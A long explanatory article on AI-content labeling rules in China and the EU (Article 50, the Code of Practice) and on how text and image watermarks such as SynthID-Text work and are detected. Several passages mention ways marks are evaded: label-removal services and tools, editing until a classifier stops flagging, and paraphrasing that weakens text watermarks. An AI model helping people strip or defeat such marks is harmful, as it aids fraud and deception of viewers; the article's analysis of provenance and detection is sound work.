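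False flags also give people a reason to evade detection. An artist whose own drawing is flagged has no AI mark to remove, so the only options are to appeal or to change the picture until the classifier stops flagging it. The same tricks help people who did use AI. If they spread, the classifier misses more AI content, and a platform that responds by making it more sensitive will flag more innocent people. Qian argues that the two kinds of error reinforce each other in this way. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the demand for evasion comes from people who were wrongly flagged. Plenty comes from people who want to pass off AI work as their own, make a fake look real, or avoid paying for the label-free version. Sellers on Taobao, a shopping site, charge for label removal, and free tools are available on GitHub. Some AI companies also offer watermark-removal features that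 can erase the visible labels they add themselves.

Correctly labeled videos can still mislead viewers. In October 2026, videos of Xiaohai, a fictional poor boy who wept about growing up with a single parent, spread on short-video platforms. Older viewers bought goods to support him, and one travelled alone by train to visit him. The accounts had labeled the videos as AI-generated, as the rules require, and some platforms had added advice to be careful. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026), a commentary in the Workers' Daily (工人日报), blames small lettering and viewers' failure to notice or understand the label. The commentator worries that labels now make fraud look compliant, and wants platforms to go beyond labeling by checking who runs such accounts and whether their labeled content is true. By then, the CAC was running a two-month campaign against fake personas in short videos.

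### Tracing and censorship

The official argument for the rules starts from cases like Xiaohai's. In the explanation that zgm.cn reproduced, the CAC says that generative AI has made content easier to produce but has also helped spread false information, and that the public wanted stricter supervision. Labels are supposed to alert people and to support "supervision and tracing" (监督溯源). Xinhua also mentions fraud, and presents labeling as a way to restore transparency without holding back innovation. This is reasonable as a policy on fraud, since the viewers who sent Xiaohai money needed a clear warning and the police needed a way to find whoever had collected it.

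The objection is that the system can be used to find critics as well as fraudsters. Suppose someone uses a Chinese AI service to make a satirical video about an official and posts it from an anonymous-looking account. Investigators could identify that person from the content number and the provider's logs, just as they could identify the maker of a fake flood photo. The platform also has the uploader's verified identity. Officials are open about wanting content to be traceable. Xinhua describes the metadata as being for "tracing responsibility", and the stated aim of the six compulsory tags is that every short video should have a traceable source and someone to hold accountable.

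The campaigns target both deceptive and political content. In the sweep that China Daily described, offences included omitting an AI label and failing to name a source for posts about public policy. The CAC's month-long campaign around the 2026 Spring Festival covered both AI misuse and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments", according to Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. In June the authorities announced penalties for AI content about the military. 香港中通社's *中國處置一批利用AI製作生成涉軍虛假信息賬號* (2026) describes accounts that had invented a child's admission to a military academy to sell height supplements, which is ordinary consumer fraud. Other accounts it lists had made spoof videos of the defence ministry's spokesman, which many countries would treat as political satire.

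It is less clear how much power labeling adds. China had identity checks and extensive control of online content long before September 2025. The stated offence in the spokesman case was damaging the military's image, so an AI label probably would not have protected the people who made the spoofs. A careful dissident can avoid being traced through the hidden number by stripping the metadata before sharing a file, but someone who shares a joke without thinking about metadata might still be traced.

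The larger risk may be selective enforcement. Qian argues that regulators tolerate some non-compliance and use recurring campaigns to keep it within bounds. There are so many unlabeled videos online that regulators have little alternative. But when so many people break a rule, officials can cite it to remove almost any AI-made post they dislike while leaving similar posts up. None of the cases above shows officials using a missing label as a pretext in this way, or using a content number to identify an anonymous critic. The campaign totals wouldn't reveal either practice, because they don't separate satire from fraud or record how investigators found anyone.

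## What the EU AI Act requires and how it is being applied

Both labeling duties in the EU's AI Act are in Article 50, which requires providers to add a hidden mark and deployers to add a visible label. The article also covers chatbots and systems that read people's emotions.

### Hidden marks from providers, visible labels from deployers

Article 50(2) applies to systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text. Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission treats marking and detection as separate requirements, so a company that embeds a watermark without giving anyone a way to read it doesn't comply. OpenAI took this approach with Sora in October 2025, when it kept the watermark detector for internal use.

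Providers must mark AI-generated output whether or not it could deceive anyone, so a cartoon dragon needs a mark just as a fake news photo does. The guidelines exclude some output that has little to do with deception, such as single words, source code, messages between machines, and drafts that stay inside a film or advertising production. Scenes that a game generates live can also go unmarked if marking isn't feasible, nobody records them, and players know that AI makes them.

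Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, including politics, public health, consumer safety and the economy. An AI-written storm warning or investor report counts, but a fantasy novel or an ordinary product description doesn't. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure when they first encounter the content, without a click or special software, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

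Both duties can apply to companies outside the EU. A foreign provider must comply if people use its system's output in the EU, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. A foreign company that posts a deepfake on the open internet normally also counts as a deployer under the Act. When a brand orders an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to its agency, only the agency has to label the result.

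### Dates and fines

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave some providers more time. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that only providers of generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. A generator launched on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day, and an advertising agency that used an older, unmarked generator in September still had to label its deepfakes.

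The rules aren't retroactive. Deepfake videos made before 2 August don't need labels, although the Commission encourages labeling them. For text, the date of publication matters, so an article that AI wrote in July needs a label if it was first published in August and no editor reviewed it.

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower limit also applies to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms, if they break the marking rule.

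The ban in Jarovsky's title also took effect on 2 December. It prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is more than twice as high as for labeling violations. A label would do little to help the victims, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the images are real.

### The four tests for a deepfake

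The Act defines a deepfake in a single sentence, which the European Commission breaks into four criteria. Content is a deepfake only if it meets all of them:

1. It closely resembles its subject, though it needn't be identical.
2. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which the Commission takes to mean an animal or other living thing.
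4. The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person.

The second criterion stretches the wording of the law. The Act refers to "existing" persons and objects, but under the Commission's reading a photorealistic portrait of a woman who never lived can be a deepfake. This makes sense given the rule's purpose, since an invented eyewitness can mislead people as effectively as a deepfake of a celebrity. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company fined over an invented person would have a serious argument there that the Act covers only real people.

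The fourth criterion depends on context. Viewers of a feature film don't expect the prairie behind the actors to be real, so an AI-generated background doesn't make the scene a deepfake. Using AI to make an actor look 30 years younger does make it one. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't meet the criterion because it has no potential to mislead, but an advertiser's image that makes a product look better than it is can meet it.

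The test is whether the content would fool people in the audience the deployer can reasonably foresee. The deployer's intentions don't matter, and neither does the judgment of an average viewer. If children or elderly people are likely to see the content, it may need a label even if it would fool only them. A company that shows a synthetic video of its chief executive in an internal newsletter doesn't have to plan for an employee leaking it.

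### Editing that needs no mark

The marking duty doesn't apply where AI only assists with *standard editing*, which means preparing existing content for publication without changing it in a material way. A related exception covers systems that don't substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission gives a long list of examples:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
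| Translating text | Summarising text |
| Minor cropping and colour correction | Extreme colour or contrast changes that alter the message |
| Removing red-eye, dust spots or noise | Adding or removing people or objects so that the meaning changes |
| Blurring faces or backgrounds | Swapping a face or altering someone's body shape |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Combining images in a way that misrepresents events |

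Some entries in the left column are generous. Translation software generates every word of the translated article, and software that colours an old photograph has to infer colours the original doesn't record. The Commission seems to care more about whether the meaning stays the same than about how much of the final file AI generated.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, an analysis of the draft Code of March 2026, names beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as borderline cases. Under the July guidelines, face swaps need a mark, image captions don't, and an extended background in an advertisement usually doesn't create a deepfake. Beauty filters remain difficult because the Commission tolerates "cosmetic adjustments" but not substantial changes to a face, and many filters do something in between.

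### Private users, editors and satirists

The exemption for deepfakes made by private individuals covers only purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission treats anyone who regularly earns money from an activity as acting professionally, so an influencer with sponsors can't use the exemption. An unpaid volunteer who makes a deepfake on behalf of a political party can't use it either, because the party is then the deployer.

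AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation has editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must deal with the substance of the text and include fact-checking. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The publisher must also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. The exception covers only text, so a newspaper must still label a deepfake photo even if an editor has approved it.

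Artists and satirists must still disclose deepfakes, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest putting the disclosure in the opening or closing credits, in an exhibition leaflet or on the cinema ticket. This lighter duty applies only if the work's artistic or satirical character is evident to the audience. The Commission wants the ordinary rules to apply to works that both inform and entertain, which could include a documentary with a synthetic re-enactment.

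### Three examples

Suppose a newspaper's picture editor uses an AI tool to correct the colours in a photograph of a street protest. The tool doesn't have to mark the file and the newspaper doesn't have to label it, because minor colour correction is standard editing and doesn't turn a photo into a deepfake. If the editor instead darkens the picture until a calm afternoon looks threatening, or uses the tool to remove a line of police officers, the file needs a mark and the newspaper would probably have to label it. The Commission is stricter about altered backgrounds in news photographs than in advertisements.

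The same tool can perform both kinds of edit, so its provider needs a way to tell them apart. A cautious provider may prefer to mark every file, which is simpler but makes the mark less informative, because a detector could then give the same result for a photo with corrected colours as for one from which AI has removed the police.

In the second example, a lobby group clones a minister's voice and publishes a recording in which she appears to promise a tax cut. The recording meets all four criteria, whatever the group intended. The voice generator's provider must mark the audio, and the group must disclose that it is artificial. Under the Code, this disclosure means a short spoken disclaimer at the start, in either the language of the recording or English, plus a visual label if the listener's device has a screen. Long recordings should also include reminders.

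If a private citizen made the same recording for fun and posted it, only the provider would have a duty. A comedy programme could put the disclosure in the episode description, as long as the satire was obvious. Even if the recording were correctly labelled, the minister could rely on data protection law or national laws that protect a person's voice.

In the third example, a news website asks a chatbot to summarise a reporter's article about a town council decision. The website must label the summary unless an editor checks the facts and the publisher takes responsibility for it. This exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes to the text after the editor has approved it. The Code lets established media companies rely on their existing procedures. It asks other publishers to describe their review process but not to document each review, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether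 the exception applies.

In principle, the chatbot's provider still has to mark the summary, but plain text can't carry metadata, and the Code doesn't require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens. A 100-word news summary could therefore reach readers with no visible label or hidden mark, even if the provider and publisher had both followed the Code.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but doesn't specify a technique. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 provides the details. Bontcheva and five other independent experts drafted it over nine months with input from more than 187 participants. The Code is voluntary and adds no legal duties. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have since judged it adequate for showing compliance (European Commission,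 *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026).

If a company signs the Code, authorities will mainly check whether it has kept its commitments, and may count those commitments in its favour when they set a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information. It also suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, so they will probably be assessed against the Code too.

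Providers who sign must mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with at least two layers, including digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A single layer is enough for plain text and for closed devices, such as a car's navigation system, whose output can't leave the product. A provider may also use a different technique if it can prove the result is at least as good.

Bontcheva and colleagues also address what happens after content is marked. Signatories must try to keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their system, must forbid users to tamper with it, and may not offer tools designed to defeat the marks. The ban on such tools would rule out the removal features that some AI companies in China offer.

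Signatories must provide a free detector for every marking technique they use, and it must be open to the public if the public may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files if the detector is expensive to run, but it may not charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or authorities. The detector must delete uploaded content immediately after the check. Providers may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and could lead to false accusations. They must still give access to verified users from groups such as the media, schools and research organisations, but ordinary readers may have no official tool for checking a suspicious article.

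The Code turns the Act's four adjectives into criteria, but none of them has a numerical pass mark:

| Criterion | What it means | How a provider shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | People can obtain and understand the detector's result | An assessment from the user's point of view, possibly with a panel study |
| Reliability | The detector is accurate on unaltered files | Error rates for marked and unmarked content of different kinds and lengths |
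| Robustness | It remains accurate after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | The same error rates after compression, cropping, paraphrasing, re-recording or attempts to remove or copy a mark |
| Interoperability | Detection works across different companies' systems | Open standards for metadata now, and a common solution for watermarks by 2 February 2027 |

The Code requires only "low" error rates, with no fixed threshold, and providers can use their own tests until common benchmarks exist. There are good reasons to avoid fixed numbers, since a threshold that suits a three-minute song may be impossible for a short paragraph, and any figure could soon be out of date. But if a detector misses one in ten images after compression, a regulator has no agreed figure to show that this is too many. The Code also doesn't require companies to publish their test results. WITNESS (2026), a human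 rights group that works with video, had said that public reporting in the second draft needed strengthening.

The February deadline matters to anyone who has a suspicious file and doesn't know which generator made it. Until companies connect their watermark detectors, that person may have to try them one by one. The Code allows several solutions, such as a shared detector, a standard way to send one query to many detectors, or a readable "signpost" in the file that identifies the right detector.

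### The EU icon

Deployers can use a free EU icon or an equivalent label of their own. The icon shows the letters "AI", either alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". Deployers can add their own text to the basic, letters-only version. Bontcheva and colleagues report that in user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with a word better than the letters alone.

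Unlike China's standard, the Code sets no minimum size or duration. The label must stay visible long enough for people to notice it, stand out from its background and require no click. In a video, it must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. This is more demanding than the Chinese minimum of two seconds at the opening. But compliance is harder to check, because people can reasonably disagree about whether an icon is noticeable, whereas an inspector can measure whether Chinese characters fill 5% of a frame.

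### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The European Commission lists 103 for the providers' section and 219 for the deployers' section, so 56 organisations had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image-generator company Black Forest Labs and the video-avatar company Synthesia. Meta confirmed in July that it would sign. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as a continuation of the labeling approach the company announced in February 2024.

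Several large providers of generative AI haven't signed the Code. They include xAI, which develops Grok, the image and video companies Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and Adobe, and ElevenLabs, which is known for cloned voices, as well as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Most of these companies specialise in realistic pictures, video or sound, or offer popular tools for making them, so the Code doesn't cover a large part of the deepfake supply. They still have to obey Article 50 if they offer their systems in the EU, and some may already mark their output well. Adobe, for instance, helped to found C2PA.

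The deployers' list is longer but has few of the organisations that shape what most Europeans see. It includes Getty Images, Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, along with some Lithuanian and Greek news sites and many small agencies. Google and Meta signed only as providers, and X and TikTok appear in neither section.

### Why platforms fall under another law

A platform isn't the deployer of the deepfakes its users post, because it didn't decide to use AI to make them. The EU regulates how platforms handle such content mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and other intermediaries. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including disinformation and harm to elections.

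Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA lists prominent markings on realistic fakes among the measures that platforms can take. The European Commission describes these as "possible" measures that platforms "may adopt". A platform must address a serious risk, but it could remove deceptive videos or show them to fewer people instead of marking them. The provision also covers fakes made without AI, such as a photo altered by hand, and in that respect it is broader than the AI Act.

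Platforms' reports to the EU suggest that they rely much more on removal than on labeling. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* examines the public database in which platforms must explain their moderation decisions. Between September 2023 and April 2026, they filed about 153 million statements in the category "synthetic media". About 130 million concerned removals, 19 million concerned demotions and 1.4 million (just under 1%) concerned labels. These figures can't show how often platforms label AI content, because they count statements rather than posts and platforms may add labels without reporting them. They also don't prove that the content was removed because it was synthetic. Facebook filed more than three-quarters of the statements, so the figures mostly reflect one company's reporting habits.

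Both laws apply when a deployer publishes through a platform. An advertising agency can use the platform's AI-labeling tool to meet its duty under the AI Act, as long as the resulting notice is clear. But the agency remains responsible for the label even though the platform controls how it is displayed. The Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps, such as putting conditions in their contracts with distributors. A small agency has little power to negotiate such terms with a platform like Instagram, though a large broadcaster may be able to negotiate them with its distributors.

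### The main criticisms

The personal-use exemption leaves a gap. A hobbyist's fake video of a prime minister can reach millions of people with no visible label, and nobody will have broken Article 50 if the generator added its hidden mark. The video can mislead viewers whether or not its creator was paid. Defenders of the exemption can point out that the creator may still be liable under other laws, and that the DSA requires very large platforms to deal with the risk. Policing every private post would also require a lot of surveillance. China does place the duty on private users, but unlabeled videos are still easy to find there. A duty on every user wouldn't close the gap by itself, though I would not conclude from this that the exemption is harmless.

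A related complaint is that only machines can read most of the marks. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by their first exposure. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone decides to check a file and opens a detector, but someone who suspects nothing will not check. The counterargument is that visible labels on every AI-assisted email and holiday picture would be tiresome, and that platforms can read the hidden marks and warn viewers automatically. This division of work is sensible if platforms cooperate, but the Commission only encourages them to do so, and Indicator found their labels inconsistent in a March 2026 audit.

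Lawmakers are also worried about the burden on small firms. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in their amending regulation that delays in standards and national supervision had made compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. A two-person company that adapts an image model may have to arrange signed metadata, a watermark, a detector and regular tests, though it can use open standards or rely on marks added by the model's developer rather than build everything itself. The Code also allows small firms to submit simpler paperwork, and about half of the July signatories were small and recent companies. A small provider is still responsible if the marks it relies on don't work. It can argue that a measure costs too much for the benefit, but it can't argue that the measure is technically infeasible just because it lacks staff.

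In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS also warned that signed metadata might contain personal data and that companies could disagree about what counts as personal data. Under the final Code, providers must leave privacy-sensitive information out of the optional details they add, and any exceptions must comply with data protection law. WITNESS also raised the problem of models whose weights anyone can download. Under the guidelines, Article 50 applies to complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but a developer that releases only a model has no duty to mark output. The Commission encourages such developers to build marks into the model. A company that turns the model into a product has to mark the output even if the developer has not done so.

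### Enforcement so far

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises marking when one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most deployers, so a French newspaper and a Polish advertising agency answer to different regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions, which can be fined up to €750,000. Anyone who believes a company has broken Article 50 can complain, and authorities can also act without a complaint.

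As of early December 2026, there was no clear public record of an investigation or fine under Article 50. Jarovsky mentions none in her 2 December account of the new obligations and penalties. It was too early to read much into this, because deployers had been under the labeling duty for only four months, and the marking duty for older generators, including many of the most widely used, had only just begun.

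## Invisible watermarks in text and images

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a company that wants to mark it has to put the signal into the words themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 10 August 2026 that it would do this, in a help-page article that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) covered the next day. The help page didn't explain the method, which Anthropic described four days later in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

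### Claude's text watermark

Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 add the watermark to their text, whether people use them through Anthropic's apps, its developer interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to limit it to one region. In October, OpenAI decided to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex by default only in the EU, and to let developers anywhere switch the watermark on, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

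Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks by early December, when the EU's grace period for older generators ended. The list went back to Claude Opus 3. Text from six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choice is.

Neither Claude's watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. A detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude helped produce a passage. Unlike China's metadata, the watermark contains no content number for investigators to look up. An investigator with Claude's detector could learn that an anonymous pamphleteer probably used Claude, but not which account the text came from.

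Most people can't run the detector. Anthropic offers it in a private preview to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and EU civil society organisations, plus some companies that need to check their own output. OpenAI also limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Companies also have reason to be cautious because a cheat with an open detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

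### How a detector finds the pattern

A language model writes one token at a time by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one, partly at random. A watermark uses that randomness.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest scheme. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two groups, which can be equal in size. It slightly raises the probability of every token in the favoured group, and the model then draws a token as usual. The division changes at every step, so a word in the favoured group after "cold and" may be in the other group after "wet and". Readers therefore can't spot the watermark by looking for a fixed list of favoured words.

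The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It reconstructs the division at each step and counts how many tokens fall in the favoured half. In text without the watermark, about half of them should do so by chance, like heads in a series of coin tosses. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far such counts typically stray from the average, is half the square root of the number of tokens. With N tokens, of which G are favoured, the score is:

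z = (G − N/2) / (√N/2)

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens is expected to contain 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the count is about 4.2 standard deviations above the expected number. A count at least that high would occur in only about one in 90,000 unmarked passages. In a passage of 50 tokens with the same 65% rate, the count is only 2.1 standard deviations above the expected number, which would occur by chance in about one in 60 passages.

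| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens at a 65% rate | Standard deviations above average | Chance of this in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion |

The score grows with the square root of the passage's length, so doubling the score takes a passage four times as long. A platform that checked a million short human comments and flagged every score above 2.1 would wrongly flag about 17,000 of them. With a threshold of 4.2, it would wrongly flag about 11. These estimates treat tokens as independent coin tosses, which is only roughly accurate because people repeat phrases.

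A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more marked text. If the company accepts false alarms on 1% of unmarked passages, a 200-token passage needs at least 117 favoured tokens to count as marked. About 98% of passages written at the 65% rate would reach that number. A 50-token passage needs at least 34, and only about 40% of marked passages of that length would reach it.

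These figures help explain the 200-token threshold (roughly 150 words) in the EU's Code of Practice. But detection is still far from certain at that length. OpenAI tested its own method, textGrain, with a target of 1% false alarms. On psychology texts, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics.

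### The SynthID-Text tournament

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024 and applies to text from its Gemini chatbot. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) calls Gemini the first real-world deployment of a watermark for language models.

Instead of raising the probabilities of half the vocabulary, SynthID-Text runs a knockout tournament between words that the model has already proposed. *MirrorMark* (2026) sets out the procedure. With two rounds, a tournament for the next word in "The weather today was cold and…" could go like this:

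1. The model draws four candidates using its normal probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. Here it draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy".
2. The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each word a score. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score from each pair. "Overcast" beats one "grey", and "windy" beats the other.
3. The remaining two get new scores for the second round. "Overcast" beats "windy", and the model writes "overcast".

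To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores of its words. Marked text has a higher average score than chance would produce, and the evidence builds up with length. By default, SynthID-Text uses 30 rounds with two candidates in each match, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). Actually running 30 rounds would require more than a billion draws for every word, but a formula can give the same result directly. Later rounds add less evidence because the remaining candidates vary less. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID-Text can therefore give those rounds less weight.

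The tournament also preserves the model's original word probabilities when averaged across keys, which the simple scheme does not. Take one round in which the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. It draws the same word twice in 52% of cases (36% for "overcast" and 16% for "grey"), and the key then has no effect. In the other 48% it draws one of each, and the key determines which one is chosen. The probability of "overcast" therefore rises to 84% if the key favours that word at this point in the text, and falls to 36% if the key favours "grey". Both outcomes are equally likely across keys, so the average is 60%, the model's original figure. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem, which holds for any set of words and any number of rounds.

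The same arithmetic shows why predictable text carries little of the watermark's signal. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, two draws differ in just under 2% of cases, so the key almost never affects which word is chosen. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica". A model also has no choice of words when it copies a quotation accurately. Computer code often has to be exact too, although comments in the code allow more variation. A 400-token program may therefore be harder to identify than a 200-token essay.

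Outsiders without the key can find out whether a model uses such a watermark if they can send it enough queries. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* describes a successful test on Gemma-7B, a small Google model to which the researchers had added SynthID-Text. They found no watermark in text from the developer interface of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which matched Google's account of where it used the method. A regulator could use similar tests to check whether a provider watermarks its output, but not to determine who or what wrote a particular article.

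### SynthID in images

Google also uses the name SynthID for watermarks in images, audio and video, which work differently because they can't rely on word choice. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million colour values, and software can change many of them slightly without a visible difference. In the version Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, one neural network adds a faint pattern to the pixels and a second, trained with the first, checks for it.

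OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, and uses it alongside signed C2PA metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's checking tool, which looks for both. If it finds neither, the picture may still have come from OpenAI, because both marks can be lost. The public has no comparable tool for checking OpenAI's text.

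*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as further SynthID partners. ElevenLabs has not signed the EU's Code, so a company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. Companies that share a watermarking technique don't necessarily share a detector. OpenAI's detection tool covered only OpenAI's own content at launch.

### Does watermarking make writing worse?

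The technology writer John Gruber argues against Claude's watermark in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He says that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model should always choose the word that fits best. Because a watermark sometimes makes the best word less likely, he concludes that "by definition it must make text worse". He also objects that the watermark affects private conversations nobody will ever need to check. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls the loss of exactness a "precision problem" in its briefing *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

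Gruber is right that the key changes individual choices. In the example above, it raises the probability of "overcast" from 60% to 84% at one point in a text and lowers it to 36% at another. But he compares this with a model that always picks the best word, and chatbots don't normally work that way. Without a watermark, the same model would still write "grey" 40% of the time, because it uses a random number to choose between the words. SynthID-Text replaces that random number with one that the key can reproduce. His argument is stronger against the simple scheme, which he describes in his article, because raising the probabilities of half the vocabulary makes unlikely words somewhat more common overall.

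The theorem is also limited because it concerns an average over many possible keys, while a company may use one key for a long time. If the same few words repeatedly preceded a choice, the key would push that choice in the same direction every time. As a safeguard, SynthID-Text leaves repeated contexts unmarked, which somewhat weakens the signal.

Google DeepMind tested the effect on about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both in favour of the watermarked text, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gruber replies that nobody clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot named bananas instead of pineapple as a favourite fruit. This is a fair criticism, since even a very large sample won't reveal differences in style that people don't use the buttons to report.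 In a second test, which better addresses this criticism, human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

Anthropic also reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests. Raters could still have missed a subtle loss, which is the kind Gruber cares about, but there is little mathematical reason to expect one on average.

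Two of the Code's co-chairs have also rejected the claim that watermarks spoil AI writing (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed.

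Her exception for short texts is consistent with the calculation for the simple scheme. To reach 4.2 standard deviations, a 50-token text would need 40 favoured tokens, or 80%, compared with 65% for a 200-token text. The software would have to override the model's word choices much more often, and readers might notice. The 200-token threshold therefore protects the quality of short texts as well as the reliability of detection.

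Watermarks may affect more than the quality of prose. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reports on research suggesting that they can change how a model behaves and make it less secure.

### A likelihood is not proof of authorship

Many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after the announcement, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. Some feared that anyone who found a watermark in their writing would assume AI had done all the work.

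The concern is reasonable because the watermark shows only that Claude probably processed some of the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that if an employee writes a press release and asks Claude to clean it up or translate it, the company could end up with an AI watermark on a draft a person wrote. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* mentions that the mark could also carry over when someone quotes a passage from Claude.

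How much the result depends on the kind of help is easy to see in the simple scheme. Imagine a 400-token essay by a human author:

- If Claude corrects the grammar and chooses 40 tokens, the expected count is 206 favoured tokens, only 0.6 standard deviations above average. More than a quarter of unmarked essays would score at least as high.
- If Claude rewrites half of the essay, the expected count is 230, or 3 standard deviations.
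- If Claude translates the essay, it chooses every token. The expected count is 260, or 6 standard deviations, the same as for an essay that Claude invented.

Gruber warns that anyone who has Claude proofread their prose now risks having the whole piece flagged as AI. That risk is small for light corrections but high for translation, even though the European Commission's guidelines don't require a mark on translated text. CEPA cites a British Council estimate that only about one in five English speakers grew up with the language. Many of the others use AI to polish or translate their own ideas, so they could face more suspicion than native speakers who don't need that help.

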